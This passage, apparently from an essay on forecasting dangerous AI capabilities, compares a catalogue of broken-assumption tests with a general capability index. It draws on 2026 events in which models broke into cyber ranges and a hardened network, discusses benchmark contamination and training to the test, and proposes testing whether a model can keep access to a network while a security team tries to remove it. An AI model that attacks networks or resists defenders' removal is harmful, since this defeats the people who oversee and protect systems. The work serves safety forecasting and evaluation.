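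That information could have helped to forecast the takeover of Zero Energy. Someone who saw only the index in September would have expected a somewhat better model, close to the trend line. The line in the September 1 edition, fitted to models released by June, reaches 165.3 on the day of Astra's release, with a 90 percent range from 162.0 to 170.8. Someone who also saw the jump on ARC-AGI-3 would have had a reason to expect jumps elsewhere, and one did occur on the hardened network.

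But a forecaster in September also had direct evidence. Before the launch, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, while it had rated Sol one level lower. At the launch, it said Astra met the "Critical" threshold. Those statements were better evidence of the danger to hardened networks than the games were. The catalogue may therefore have added information to a general index, but it probably added little to an index combined with cyber tests.

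### A profile or a single number

The catalogue arranges benchmark scores and is not an alternative to them, because every entry is based on a benchmark. It sorts results by environment and keeps a profile of five answers, while an index merges results into one number.

The yes-or-no format discards much of this information. The catalogue reduces the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from July to December to a single change in September. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 percent in December, and 97.5 percent with general memory features, but it would get the same blank entry as models that scored less than 1 percent. A catalogue of scores would avoid this, and its only disadvantage would be that it is less simple.

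An index can also show how a model's ability varies by field. Lee's breakdown gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Epoch AI also publishes a cyber capability index, which includes many cyber benchmarks that its general index leaves out. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses it to show that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For attacks on networks, the cyber index is a stronger alternative to the catalogue than the general index is.

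The useful comparison is therefore between sorting scores by subject and sorting them by environment. Sorting by subject works well when new dangers resemble existing tests in that subject. Sorting by environment could help when they don't, for example if models pass every cyber test on undefended networks and nobody knows how they would do against a security team. AISI's ranges have mostly been undefended. The last two rows of the catalogue show this gap in testing, which a high cyber score doesn't reveal.

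### Everything rises together

Index values, game scores, time horizons and cyber results all rose during 2026. Any two quantities that rise over the same months will be correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. AISI sees cyber skill as largely a by-product of general improvement in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a general index already contains most of the information a forecaster needs, and the catalogue would only repeat it less precisely.

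Comparing models of similar general ability would remove the common trend. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out 15 days apart in July, and their values in the September 1 edition are almost identical, at 161.6 and 161.1. But in the standard harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Sol scored 7.8 percent. Opus 5 should get further than Sol on Zero Energy if the ability to learn hidden rules matters for attacks, and about as far if general ability alone determines the result.

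Sol failed every run, but AISI has published no result for Opus 5. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. The number of stages each model completes would be more informative than whether it finishes, since both could fail. One pair of models wouldn't be conclusive, because the two also differ in their training and in how much their makers emphasized cyber skills. A dozen such pairs would be much better evidence than the sequence of events in 2026.

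Missing results make this comparison harder. On the day of Astra's release, Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra* that Claude Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 score. Fable 5 had held the record on the index since June. For almost three months, forecasters had an index value for the leading model but couldn't fill in its known-rules entry.

### Three events and 32 profiles

Five yes-or-no entries allow 32 profiles. A warning rule labels each profile as dangerous or safe, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. If we require, reasonably, that dropping another assumption never makes an agent safer, 7,581 rules remain, still far too many to choose between with only three events. Under the entry rules above, the leading models had only two profiles during those events, one in April and July and another in December, so the other 30 are untested.

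Consider the earlier forecaster, who moves from 20 to 40 percent after reading the catalogue. If 40 percent were always the correct probability, it would take about 29 independent forecasts, on average, for the outcomes to favor the catalogue over the index by 20 to 1. The three events of 2026 are too few, and they aren't independent, since all three concern network attacks, two come from AISI's ranges, and two involve OpenAI's models.

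Researchers could get more data by forecasting test results instead of waiting for rare events. Testing ten models on five cyber ranges would give 50 results, each recording how many stages the model completed. These results wouldn't be fully independent either, and they wouldn't cover biology. But they would show whether a model's profile predicts its result better than its index value does.

### Training on whatever is tracked

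Once a measure becomes important, AI companies can train their models to do well on it. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can happen with the benchmarks in its index, and sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do it more aggressively. The index would then overstate how capable those models are.

OpenAI was concerned that its models' exposure to old software flaws might have affected their ExploitBench scores, so it built a new version of the benchmark from flaws that appeared between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original and 39 percent on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Exposure to the older flaws probably explains part of that gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Without scores for older models on both versions, nobody can separate the two causes.

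The catalogue is more exposed to this problem than the index. The original index combined 38 benchmarks, so training on one of them would move it only slightly. A catalogue entry rests on one or two tests, so a single company might fill in the known-rules entry by training a model on thousands of small games with hidden rules. Such training may also produce a real ability to learn new rules, in which case the alarm would be justified. An entry should require at least two tests with little in common, one of them made after the model's training ended, to distinguish that ability from practice on similar games.

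Keeping the tasks hidden, as ARC Prize does, doesn't prevent this kind of training. Developers would find it harder to prepare for a test that combines several false assumptions in a way nobody has published.

### Thresholds chosen afterward

Small changes to the rule for dating an entry can move its date by months. The table shows when agents stopped needing the known-rules assumption under different reasonable dating rules.

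| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| A model in any harness solves the public games that the harness's designers worked on | April 2026 |
| At least 5% in the standard harness | July 9, 2026 |
| At least 25% in the standard harness | July 24, 2026 |
| At least 50% in the standard harness | September 3, 2026 |
| At least 90% in the standard harness | Not yet |

Under the first rule, the catalogue gave three months' notice of the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the second it gave two days, and under any of the others it missed the event. Someone who wanted to show that the catalogue predicted the break-in could therefore pick the first rule. The index's warning level leaves room for the same kind of choice, because the level of 159 was set by looking at which models had already succeeded.

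Another weakness of the 50 percent rule is that an attacker doesn't need to succeed half the time. Claude Mythos Preview completed April's range in 3 of 10 attempts, which would count as a failure under the rule, and a newer version passed in May with 6 of 10. Yet if attempts are independent, five tries at 30 percent give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts have also become cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A lower threshold would be more useful for dangers where failed attempts cost little, although it would raise more false alarms.

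Forecasters can avoid choosing thresholds to fit the past by publishing them before the next event. The stationarity entry is a good place to start because it is still blank. A forecaster could predict now that some model will keep its access to a test network while a security team tries to remove it, and that this will happen within six months of a general model succeeding in at least half of the coding tasks that change partway through. A competing forecast could name a level on a stated edition of the cyber index at which a model will do this.
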